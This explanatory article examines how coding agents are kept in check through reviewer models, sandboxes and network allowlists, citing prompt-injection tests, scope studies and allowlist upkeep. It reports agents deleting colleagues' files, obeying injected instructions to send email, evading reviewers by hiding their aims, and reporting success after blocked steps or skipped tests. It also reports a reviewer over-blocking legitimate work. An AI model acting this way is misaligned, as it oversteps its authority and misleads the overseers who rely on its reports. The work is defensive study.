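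OpenAI tested safety mostly on invented cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible deletions, missing about one in ten. It refused 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. These rates can't establish whether Codex's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic measured its 17% on real actions that the agent had attempted.

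Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking in April, but OpenAI has changed it since. According to the blog post *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026), a release on 5 August introduced safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities. Version 0.164.0, which researchers tested in the autumn, used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer.

### When the request leaves out the limits

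The best independent test of recent versions gave worse results than either company's own figures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments without saying whose files it could delete. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but it tried to delete a colleague's as well, and the reviewer allowed it.

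| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

No reviewer reliably distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones on these tasks. The table doesn't rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. Codex's reviewer also had to judge more commands than usual, because the set-up required approval for any command that changed something inside the sandbox.

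The high rates mostly reflect missing information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor any earlier output contained the rule the action broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a certain person and component, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's reviewer missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20%, and Codex's between 20% and 26%. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

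A person has an advantage that Anthropic's experiment didn't test. The user in the example knows whose files they meant, so they could refuse the deletion if they noticed the wrong owner. They could also write the limit down at the start for both the agent and the reviewer to apply, which would require their attention once instead of dozens of times. The limits stated in the study came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Ordinary users will forget some limits, and Yang and colleagues didn't test how well partial statements work.

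Yang and colleagues also measured the effect of withholding tool results, by running a reconstructed reviewer with several different models on attempts to cancel jobs by number. With the limits stated but no tool results, the reviewers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, because a job number alone doesn't show who owns the job. With the results included, they missed 4%. However, the study didn't place hostile text in the reviewer's input, the risk that led Anthropic to withhold the results.

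Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help either. OpenAI reported in April that more powerful models did better in its tests, but in Yang and colleagues' study, replacing Codex's reviewer with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised its misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model declined to answer any of the second-stage checks, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. In another set of tasks, this reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

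Some of Codex's remaining mistakes came from how its reviewer combines its ratings of how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions even though it had rated their authorisation as low. Its explanations for nearly all of them mentioned that the effect was small or reversible. OpenAI says Auto-review can approve an action because it is low-risk or because it is risky but sufficiently authorised, so it may let an agent delete a colleague's files if the loss seems minor.

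### What the text of a command leaves out

People and reviewer models can also both miss what a command does through the code it starts. The command `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and recompiles the project, but the project's Makefile specifies what to delete, and it could list the source code. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which files it will delete.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. It also used 682 tasks from SABER, a set of ordinary development requests that can cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly.

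| Approval system | Harm in the SABER tasks | Harm in the hidden-tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, used inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, and ran the no-approval comparison in a different harness, so their figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it. The hidden-tool result still makes sense for any reviewer that sees only the command, because the user asked for that exact command and nothing in its text was suspicious.

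Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a reviewer model a short report of the files changed, the credentials read, and the hosts the command tried to contact. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In one task, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper's reviewer refused it after the report showed the change.

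To check that Caper wasn't just stricter, Wu and colleagues gave each of the 102 tasks a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. In the benchmark's own harness, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the twins. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins because it couldn't tell which tools were safe.

For a network request, such a report could show the developer or the reviewer that a test script had read a password file before trying to reach an unknown host. But restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data already sent, so the trial run must block network access or limit it to safe destinations. A hostile program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ended. Neither set of tasks included a program designed to fool Caper.

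### A judgement is not a guarantee

The main objection to reviewer models is that they can give different answers to the same request, whereas an allowlist always gives the same answer for a given host name. Because of this inconsistency, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, remained unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Yang and colleagues found that when Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

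Willison also pointed out that auto mode's default rules allowed the agent to install libraries the project already lists. On the day auto mode came out in March, an attack reached users through LiteLLM, a widely used library. If a project doesn't pin its libraries to exact versions, an approved install command can fetch a compromised version.

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their reviewers offer no guarantees. Anthropic argues that an imperfect reviewer can still be useful and should be compared with what users would do otherwise, since many of them turn approval requests off or answer them by reflex. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar case, and describe Auto-review as trading certainty for flexibility. Unlike a fixed rule, a reviewer model has at least a chance of telling a deletion the user wanted from one the agent decided on by itself.

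Codex keeps the sandbox underneath Auto-review, so a wrong approval opens the boundary for one action. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox with narrow rules instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, doesn't require a sandbox. If the developer hasn't turned one on, a wrong approval lets the command run with the developer's full access.

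That arrangement now affects more people. Auto mode was at first the default only on some of Anthropic's plans. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code, from version 2.1.283 on.

OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The company also warns against relying on Auto-review to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

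Developers can keep some decisions for themselves without approving every request. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for `git push` still triggers a prompt in auto mode, so a person confirms each push while the reviewer handles the rest. A handful of these prompts a day would avoid the long runs of prompts after which the testers paid the least attention.

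## How is an allowlist kept accurate over months of use?

Allowlists tend to grow because a missing host causes a command to fail and gets noticed, whereas a host that is no longer needed causes no failure that would prompt anyone to look for it. Each leftover entry gives a malicious library another place to send data.

Research on agent permissions has mostly dealt with granting them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, though most of the five commercial agents it examined do. For now, an allowlist entry usually stays until someone decides to look for it and remove it.

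### Starting with a ready-made list

A team can write its own first allowlist or start with a preset from the agent's maker. The table compares four presets, based on documentation that is either undated or dated between December 2025 and July 2026. Kiro is Amazon's coding agent, and GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents as automated jobs on GitHub.

| Preset | What it includes | Who maintains it |
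|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud, "Common dependencies" | 71 domains for code hosting, packages and build tools | OpenAI |
| Claude Code cloud sessions, default level | About 200 entries, 14 of them wildcards, including cloud platforms and monitoring services | Anthropic |
| Kiro, "Common dependencies" | The same 71 domains as Codex, plus two of Amazon's | Amazon |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Separate groups, such as `defaults` and `node` | GitHub |

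With a preset, package installs mostly work on the first day, but the preset also allows many hosts the project will never need. A Python project that uses Codex's list can also connect to registries for Ruby, Haskell and Perl. Anthropic's longer list includes Datadog and Sentry, which collect logs and error reports from their customers' programs. Anyone can become a customer, so a hostile library could send data to an attacker's account there. The groups in GitHub's *Network Permissions* avoid some of this unneeded access, because a JavaScript project can choose `node` and leave out the other languages.

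Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* listed four access levels in July 2026: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Trusted was the default. By December, Anthropic had renamed it Limited, which is a more accurate name because its allowlist includes many hosts that serve content uploaded by strangers. Custom uses the user's own list, with a checkbox to also include the default entries.

The "None" network setting means different things in Codex cloud and Claude Code's cloud sessions. In Codex cloud, it is an empty allowlist that the user can add hosts to. In Claude Code, it turns off the session's own network, but the agent can still reach its model, use GitHub through a separate proxy, and use connectors, whose traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. A team that reviews only its domain list would miss the connectors.

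According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, the company's cloud agents had unrestricted internet access as of August 2026 unless somebody set limits for a user, a team or a saved environment.

The vendors' lists also contain outdated entries. The lists from Codex, Anthropic and Kiro's *Internet Access* all include `rubyforge.org`, a Ruby code host that closed in 2014, and `continuum.io`, the old domain of a company that renamed itself Anaconda in 2017. They also include `jcenter.bintray.com`, although JFrog announced in February 2021 that it was shutting down Bintray. OpenAI promises to keep its list up to date "based on feedback", but users are much more likely to report a missing host than an unnecessary one.

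A user who selects a preset also accepts every later change to it, usually without seeing it. Copying the list avoids this, but then nobody maintains the copy. The evaluation *Permission Denied* used a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from Anthropic's default and added none for particular tasks. A benchmark needs a fixed list so that its results are comparable, but a team using a copied list for daily work would have to add new hosts and remove dead ones itself.

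Lists written for one purpose can be far shorter. The INNOQ developer who put agents behind a Squid proxy has a list of 12 entries and rarely changes it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents at a healthcare company, gives each type of agent its own list. The research and development agents can reach only their model, GitHub and an issue tracker. Both lists suit narrow work. The INNOQ developer, for example, doesn't let the coding agents search the web and uses a browser chatbot for that research.

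### A company list with local additions

Organisations usually want some rules to apply everywhere while still letting developers add the hosts a project needs. They do this with a managed policy, which is a group of settings that administrators fix and users can't loosen. By default, Codex combines the administrators' allowlist with developers' own entries, so administrators can approve common hosts in advance and developers can still add others.

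With a stricter setting, only the administrators' allowlist applies. This setting is `managed_allowed_domains_only` in OpenAI's *Managed configuration* and `allowManagedDomainsOnly` in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's setting blocks other domains without asking the user. It also makes Claude Code ignore allowed domains from user, project and local settings, according to brewpirate's *Network & Proxy*, an unofficial copy of the settings reference.

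Suppose a company allows `registry.npmjs.org` and denies `paste.example.net`, and a developer adds both `docs.example.com` and the denied site.

| Host | Lists combined | Only the company's list counts |
|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org` | allowed | allowed |
| `docs.example.com` | allowed | refused |
| `paste.example.net` | refused | refused |
| A host on no list | approval request | refused without a request |

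The combined arrangement suits companies that mainly need to keep a few destinations blocked, because a denied destination stays blocked no matter who allows it. The exclusive list gives administrators an exact record of where agents can connect, but developers then have to wait for them to add each missing documentation site. If administrators turn on Codex's exclusive setting without writing a list of their own, developers' entries stop working and nothing replaces them.

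Codex can read managed rules from three places, in this order: a policy stored in OpenAI's cloud service, macOS device management, and a file on the computer. For each setting, Codex uses the first place that defines it, even if it defines an empty list. So if an administrator puts ten hosts in the cloud policy and five more in the local file, Codex allows only the ten. Cloud policies can also differ by user group, but Codex applies only the policy for the first group that matches, so a developer in both the payments and mobile groups gets only whichever policy comes first.

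Codex can also run without the cloud policy. OpenAI says this happens when the signed copy on the computer has expired and the download fails. A company can guard against this by repeating its most important rules in the local file, which takes effect when the cloud policy doesn't load.

Administrators who use Codex's reviewer model may have a second list to maintain. They can give the reviewer written instructions that name trusted destinations, such as an internal package server. Deleting a host from the network allowlist doesn't change those instructions, so the reviewer might keep approving requests to it.

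As of July 2026, Anthropic offered no organisation-wide allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Owners and administrators could create shared environments, each with its own allowlist, but members also kept their personal environments. Even if a company kept a shared list accurate, some sessions could still run under a different one.

OpenAI uses Codex's layers for its own staff. In its May 2026 account, the company describes cloud-managed rules, macOS preferences and local files, which let it keep a common baseline while testing different settings by team, user group or environment. The same rules apply in the desktop app, on the command line and in code editors. The published sample allows only a Microsoft login host and `*.openai.com`. It may be an extract, but a list that short can work here because an unfamiliar host is reviewed rather than automatically refused.

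### What logs can justify

OpenAI exports logs from Codex that include approval decisions, tool results, and the connections that the network proxy allowed or refused. It uses them to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, and where its settings need adjusting. OpenAI hasn't published the counts, and its account doesn't mention removing old entries, so the account is better evidence of how to find missing hosts than of how to prune a list.

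The logs also help with security alerts. When monitoring software reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI agent reads the user's original request, the approvals and any network decisions, then sends its analysis to the security team. These records help distinguish a refused connection to a documentation site during a repair from a refused upload that nobody asked for.

A log this detailed is sensitive. OpenAI records its employees' prompts, but its documentation advises other companies to leave prompt logging off unless their policies explicitly allow it. Maintaining an allowlist doesn't require prompts. The host, program, project, date and matching rule are enough for most decisions.

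INNOQ's developer does the same job by hand, checking Squid's log for refused requests and adding the hosts needed for daily work. Pruning the allowlist later also requires a log of allowed connections, because refused requests don't show which entries are no longer used.

A high number of requests is a poor reason to approve a host. A library that tries to send usage statistics on every test run will appear in the log hundreds of times, while the documentation page that explains a rare error may appear once. Past approvals are weak evidence too, because they may reflect approval fatigue or a deadline. Based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated "allow" clicks alone shouldn't be taken to mean that the user wants a standing permission. The log can be used to find candidates, but somebody still has to find out what each host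 is for.

### How entries go bad

| Problem | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the entry | The log shows no allowed connection for three months | Ask the owner, test a clean build without the entry, then remove it |
| A hasty wildcard covers too much | Only one or two hosts under it appear in the log | Replace the wildcard with those hosts |
| A one-off exception stays | The task it served has finished, or nobody recorded a task | Give every exception a date on which it stops working |
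| The domain has a new owner or purpose | Its registration changes, it redirects somewhere new, or a download site starts receiving uploads | Suspend the entry until somebody has checked who runs the host |

No study in this field has measured how quickly agents' domain lists go out of date, but research on related configuration files suggests that people seldom revise them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 files in public repositories that configure coding agents, mostly through written instructions. Of these, 58% had only one commit, so nobody had changed them since adding them. Some of the files were new, however, and Madatha treats the figure as only indicative. A firmer finding is that 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. A project that copies its settings this way may get permissions that suited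 a different project.

Few public settings files contain broad entries. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) scanned 2,660 public agent set-ups and found that 67 (2.5%) let the agent run any shell command or gave it broad access to a program such as Python. These permissions are for commands, so the rate for domain wildcards could be quite different. Public files also leave out whatever developers approve in their private settings.

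The scan also shows that automatic reviews can be wrong. Kapner and colleagues at first counted broad permissions for `find` as dangerous because that program can start other programs. Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of it, but neither their scanner nor the separate program they wrote to check it allowed for this. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. A script that reviews domain lists also needs to implement the product's matching rules precisely.

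*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the exposure that leftover permissions cause by counting the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need at each step of a task, then adding up the counts. For example, a task might have three steps that each need a different permission: reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it holds each permission only during the step that needs it, the total is zero.

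Across 12 invented workflows, average exposure was 26 when permissions were granted at the start, 13 when they were granted as needed and then kept, and zero when they expired after each step. Granting permissions only as needed halved the exposure, and the rest came from permissions kept after they had served their purpose. A domain list accumulates the same kind of unused permissions when a team approves hosts carefully but never removes any.

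Yu and colleagues also ran a small language model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated email task. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a delivery receipt with hidden instructions to send a second message to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where its permission to send had persisted, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed the legitimate task in every run. The experiment covers only one task and one weak model. The permissions also expired according to an answer key that specified exactly when each was no longer needed, whereas a team pruning its allowlist has to guess.

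Changes of ownership are harder to spot because the allowlist entry stays the same. In February 2024, Funnull bought `polyfill.io`, a domain from which many websites loaded a small JavaScript library. In June, the security company Sansec reported that the domain was delivering malicious code and that more than 100,000 sites used it. An allowlist that contained the domain would have kept allowing connections to it.

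Someone new can gain control of part of a domain while the domain's registration stays the same. Amazon's customers rent named storage areas called buckets, and for years another customer could take over a name once its owner gave it up. In February 2025, the security company watchTowr reported that it had registered about 150 abandoned buckets and, in two months, received more than eight million requests from software that still expected the old owners' files there. The registration of `amazonaws.com` never changed, so checking it would not have shown that the buckets had a new owner. It is safer to replace a wildcard for such a service with the exact hosts the project uses, and to remove each host when the project stops using it.

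Lists also become outdated when a service the team still needs moves to another host name. CodeRabbit, which makes a code-review tool, warns that GitHub can redirect downloads of released software to different delivery domains, and tells users to follow GitHub's current guidance rather than rely on one fixed name. The healthcare agents' rules in *Caging the Agents* must also be updated when the IP addresses behind approved domains change.

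### Older lists, and where the comparison fails

Administrators used lists of permitted programs for years before coding agents existed. The *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-167, recommends introducing such a list in phases, starting with a monitoring mode that records what the list would block without blocking it. Zarov and colleagues built the same feature, which they call audit mode, into the network proxy for their training sandboxes. This mode also helps when removing entries, because a team can see which requests would fail without an entry before any are blocked.

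The NIST guide also explains that a hash identifies a program more reliably than its name or location does, though administrators have to add a new hash with every software update. A matching hash confirms that the file hasn't changed since it was approved, but a host name has no hash, and whoever controls the host can change what it serves at any time. Administrators therefore need to recheck approved domains from time to time, even if nobody has edited the list.

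Firewall rules resemble an agent's allowlist because both control network connections. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), Avishai Wool examined 37 rule sets from corporate firewalls and found serious mistakes in many of them. More complex rule sets tended to have more mistakes. Wool's *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010) repeated the study with 84 rule sets from two manufacturers' firewalls. More complex rule sets again tended to have more errors, and newer versions of the firewall software showed no clear improvement.

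Both studies found a correlation, so they can't show that shortening a list prevents mistakes. Companies with complicated networks may have harder rules to write. The studies still give reason to doubt that better software alone will keep a list tidy. Agents' lists are probably edited more hurriedly than firewall rules, because specialists usually maintain a company's firewall, while any developer in the middle of a fix may be able to save a rule for an agent.

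Since Android 11, released in September 2020, Android has automatically reset an app's sensitive permissions, such as camera or location access, when the user hasn't opened the app for a few months. In September 2021, Google announced that it would extend this to phones running Android 6 to 10, starting that December. The user doesn't have to review permissions, but can exempt an app that needs to keep them.

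Automatic removal works well on a phone because the user is usually there when the app next needs the camera, and one tap restores the permission. An agent may need a removed host during an overnight run, when nobody is there to restore it. Android's test also depends on whether the user has opened the app, which is a reasonable sign that they still want it. Traffic to a host is a weaker sign, because a malicious library that uploads data every day would keep its host on the allowlist.

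An agent can also hide the effect of removing an entry. If it can't download a library, for example, it may write its own substitute and report success. A conventional build that can't download a file usually stops, and a phone app that loses access to the camera usually asks for it. A team that removes an entry therefore has to check what its agents did afterwards, as well as whether their tasks finished.

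These differences favour two kinds of expiry. A one-off exception should stop working on its expiry date, because the task it was added for should be over by then. An entry for a host in regular use should keep working after that date, so that a missed reminder doesn't stop the work, but the date should prompt the entry's owner to renew or remove it.

### One team's list over six months

A hypothetical team of eight developers maintains a web shop. In early January, they run their agents for a week on a copy of the project without customer data. The network is open, and the proxy records every host the agents contact. The log contains 31 hosts. The team allows 12, denies two that collect usage statistics, and leaves the other 17 unlisted because nobody can say why the project needs them.

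Claude Code and Codex identify an entry by its host name or pattern, so the team keeps the other details in a separate file. A script uses that file to build each product's allowlist, leaving out expired exceptions.

```toml
host    = "downloads.example.org"
reason  = "browser for the checkout tests"
owner   = "test team"
added   = 2026-01-12
expires = 2026-07-12
on_date = "ask owner"
```

The file is in version control, which records who made each change and when. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says teams can also share Claude Code's permission settings through version control, though each developer can add their own. The eight developers agree to compare those private additions with the shared list at each review.

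| Date | Change | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | The team allows 12 hosts from the log | 12 |
| January to March | It adds five entries after refused requests | 17 |
| End of March | One exception expires, two exact hosts replace a wildcard, and the team removes three unused entries | 14 |
| April | It adds a new payment service | 15 |
| 12 May | It restores one of the hosts removed in March | 16 |
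| End of June | It removes two entries that have no owner | 14 |

Two of the five early additions were poor. A developer added `*.cdn.example.net` on a Friday evening to get a release out, but the log later showed that the project used only two hosts under it. The other addition was for a one-week data migration. The developer had recorded it as an exception with an end date, so it expired automatically.

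At the March review, the log shows no traffic to three entries since mid-January. One is `downloads.example.org`. The test team's representative can't remember what it was for and doesn't read the reason recorded in the file, so the team removes it along with the other two. Nothing breaks for six weeks, because every laptop and the build server already have a saved copy of the browser.

On the night of 11 May, an agent updates the testing tool to a version that needs a newer browser. The proxy blocks the browser download, so the agent marks the checkout tests as skipped and reports that all the remaining tests pass. A developer accepts the change in the morning, and the build fails because the build server doesn't permit skipped checkout tests.

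The refused host appears in the agent's log, and the team removed each allowlist entry in a separate commit, so the fix takes a few minutes. The developers restore `downloads.example.org`, note that the project needs it whenever the testing tool changes, and set the next review for a year later.

Two weeks of audit mode in March wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the browser was already saved and no program contacted the host. The team now tests each removal by building the project on a fresh machine with no saved downloads. Claude Code's cloud sessions do part of this automatically. When a user changes the allowed hosts, Claude Code reruns the environment's setup script instead of starting from the saved environment, so a missing package source can show up in the next new session. The test could still miss a file that the project downloads only during a rare update, so the reason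 for each entry matters as much as its traffic.

At the end of June, two allowlist entries belong to a developer who has moved to another team. Nobody else knows what they are for, and a clean build passes without them. The team removes both and asks the developer to review the change before the next release.

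## How do the main configurations compare?

A developer can cut an agent off from the network, allow only a fixed list of hosts, have a person approve or reject unlisted hosts, have a reviewer model do so, or give the agent full network access on a separate machine that holds no secrets. The table rates these five configurations for one developer. The ratings apply when the first four share the same file limits, the agent can't rerun failed commands outside the sandbox, and the first two block unlisted connections without prompting the developer. "Exposed data" is whatever a hostile library or a redirected agent could send out.

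| Configuration | Interruptions | Broken tasks | Exposed data | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | None, because there is nothing to approve | Many, because every download or upload fails | Least, because commands have no route out | Low: there is no list, but someone has to install libraries in advance |
| Fixed allowlist | None, because the proxy refuses other hosts by itself | Some, when a task needs an unlisted host | Medium: listed hosts may accept uploads | High: each missing host waits for someone to edit the list |
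| Allowlist, person approves new hosts | Most: one for each new host | Few, while someone is there to answer | Medium, plus whatever a tired person lets through | Medium: answers fill gaps in the list, but saved ones need pruning |
| Allowlist, reviewer model approves new hosts | Few, because the model answers almost every request | Few: a wrong refusal usually costs a retry | Medium, plus whatever the model wrongly allows | Medium: the list and the reviewer's instructions |
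| Full network, separate machine without secrets | None, because every host is open | Few: mainly tasks that need a secret or the developer's own tools | Everything on the machine, including the code | Medium: someone has to set up the machine and rebuild it regularly |

These ratings are judgements. Experiments have tested parts of the table, mostly the first two rows.

### What a closed network breaks

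In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran one open-weight model twice on each of 30 tasks, 18 with hostile instructions and 12 harmless. In one set-up, the sandbox had no network. In another, a program outside the sandbox forwarded the agent's requests to approved hosts, much as a proxy with a fixed allowlist would. They counted a run as harmful if a secret leaked, the agent contacted a forbidden host, or a protected file changed.

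| Set-up | Harmful runs, out of 36 | Harmless runs completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 | 24 |
| No network | 0 | 12 |
| Delivery to approved hosts only | 4 | 24 |
| The same, with a check on the content | 2 | 24 |

With the network closed, the 12 harmless runs that needed it failed, and the other harmless runs succeeded. The 50% loss therefore reflects the choice of tasks, and a project whose libraries are already installed could lose far less. In all four harmful runs with delivery switched on, the secret went to an approved host. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that authorizing a destination does not authorize the data sent to it.

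They also tested a rule that approves the message itself. The first version accepted only a few exact texts. It refused both attacks, but also both legitimate uploads, because the agent had written the line breaks differently. A second version that ignored such differences allowed the legitimate uploads and still refused the attacks. This evidence comes from only four runs with one permitted message, and most real uploads have no fixed text to compare against. The agent's behaviour after the first version's refusals matters more for everyday use, because all four times it reported that it had published the message.

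*Permission Denied* provides the best evidence on tasks broken by a fixed allowlist. It tested 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 tasks. Under its strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. But that policy combined an allowlist of 205 domains with read-only system folders and a ban on administrator rights, and the allowlist probably contributed least to these effects. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, removing administrator rights alone cut the average success rate from 72.5% to 66.9%. Adding the other restrictions, including the allowlist, lowered it only to 65.1%. The allowlist by itself made just one of the 89 tasks impossible.

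Agents still ran into the network limit more than any other. Of the 2,051 runs with reliable records, 500 included at least one refused connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. Agents rarely gave up. On two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built its own substitute for something it couldn't install or download. The success rate fell from 90% to 29% on one of these tasks but stayed at 84% on the other, where a developer who looked only at the results wouldn't have noticed the limits.

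Clearer error messages can prevent some of this waste. When Cursor tested its sandbox, the agent kept repeating the same blocked command. Its engineers then changed the output to name the restriction that caused the failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. Agents recovered much better, and scores on Cursor's internal benchmark rose significantly.

### What a separate machine protects

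Prasakis distinguishes two jobs a sandbox can do. The first is to protect the developer's computer from the agent. The second is to control what passes between the sandbox and the outside world, which protects the files inside the sandbox from theft and other people's machines from attack. A separate machine with full network access does the first job well but doesn't do the second.

Unrestricted network access is acceptable if the machine contains nothing worth stealing. This rules out any source code the company wants to keep private, and any token the agent uses to download that code. Even with no secrets on the machine, a hostile program could use it to send spam or attack other people's servers from an address that belongs to the developer or the developer's employer.

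The set-up effort depends on who runs the machine. Anthropic rates it as high for a virtual machine, medium for a ready-made development container, and none for its own cloud sessions. When Anthropic sold Claude Cowork to companies, it also found that security software on a laptop can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. The isolation that contains the agent therefore hides it from the people who watch for intrusions. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

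### Fewer interruptions, more pull requests

Three companies have published figures on how much a sandbox or reviewer model reduces interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, compared with a mode that asked before most commands. It repeated the figure in May 2026 without updating it. Auto mode is now the default, so turning on the sandbox would spare new users far fewer prompts than it did in that comparison.

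Cursor published a smaller figure on 18 February 2026. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two percentages don't show that one sandbox is better, because the products asked for approval in different situations even without a sandbox. Betts and colleagues don't explain how they made the comparison. About a third of requests ran in the sandbox at the time, and if users chose whether to turn it on, the sandboxed and unsandboxed agents may have been doing different work.

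According to their article, sandboxed agents that ask for approval most often need it for internet access. Once file limits have removed the routine requests, how many remain therefore depends largely on the quality of the allowlist.

Reviewer models have the largest reported effect. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with a reviewer model than with manual approval, although the sandbox had already settled most actions.

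The figure for output is weaker. Anthropic reported in August that, among business customers who had adopted auto mode, people using the mode produced about 25% more pull requests. But those users or their companies chose it. Developers who run several agents at once have the most reason to choose auto mode, and they probably produced more pull requests already. If the people who switched were already making ten a month and everyone else eight, the same 25% gap would appear even if auto mode had no effect. Auto mode may well help, though, since an agent that doesn't wait for answers can work overnight.

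Counting pull requests can also mislead, because agents can split the same work into more of them. A fairer test would assign the mode at random, or compare the same developers before and after a change they didn't choose. Garner Health made such a change when it set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees, but Anthropic's article gives no output figures for it.

### Forty requests a session

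In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 40 outbound requests per session, and the allowlist covers 95% of them. The other two go to new hosts, and each raises an approval request. A developer who runs five sessions a day therefore gets ten approval requests a day.

| Share of requests covered | Approval requests per session | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 40 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 |
| 95% | 2 | 10 |
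| 99% | 0.4 | 2 |

An allowlist that covers 95% of requests causes half as many interruptions as one that covers 90%. If several requests go to the same unlisted host, one approval can cover them all for the session. At 95% coverage, a reviewer model that refused 1% of requests to unlisted hosts, as OpenAI's does, would refuse one request in about every 50 sessions.

More interruptions may lead more people to switch the protection off, which can make a stricter list less safe overall. Anthropic describes an agent's risk as having two parts, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying them, and allowing for sessions without protection, gives a simple formula:

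```text
expected loss = (1 − s) × p_on × D_on  +  s × p_off × D_off
```

Here *s* is the share of sessions that the developer runs in bypass mode with the sandbox also off. *p_on* is the yearly chance of a data theft if every session ran with the sandbox on, and *D_on* is the average damage from each theft. *p_off* and *D_off* are the same quantities with the sandbox off.

To continue the invented example, suppose a theft costs $100,000 in either case and has a 2% chance of happening each year with the sandbox off. A looser allowlist that covers 95% of requests lowers that chance to 0.4%, and a stricter one that covers 80% lowers it to 0.2%.

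| Share of sessions with the sandbox off | Expected yearly loss, looser list | Expected yearly loss, stricter list |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $480 | $290 |
| 15% | $640 | $470 |
| 25% | $800 | $650 |

The stricter list is better in every row, but each row assumes the same share for both lists, and the stricter list's extra approval requests may raise its share. If the looser list's two requests a session leave the share at 5%, while the stricter list's eight push it to 25%, the looser list comes to $480 and the stricter list to $650. The two break even when the stricter list raises the share to about 16%, which is 11 percentage points above the looser list's.

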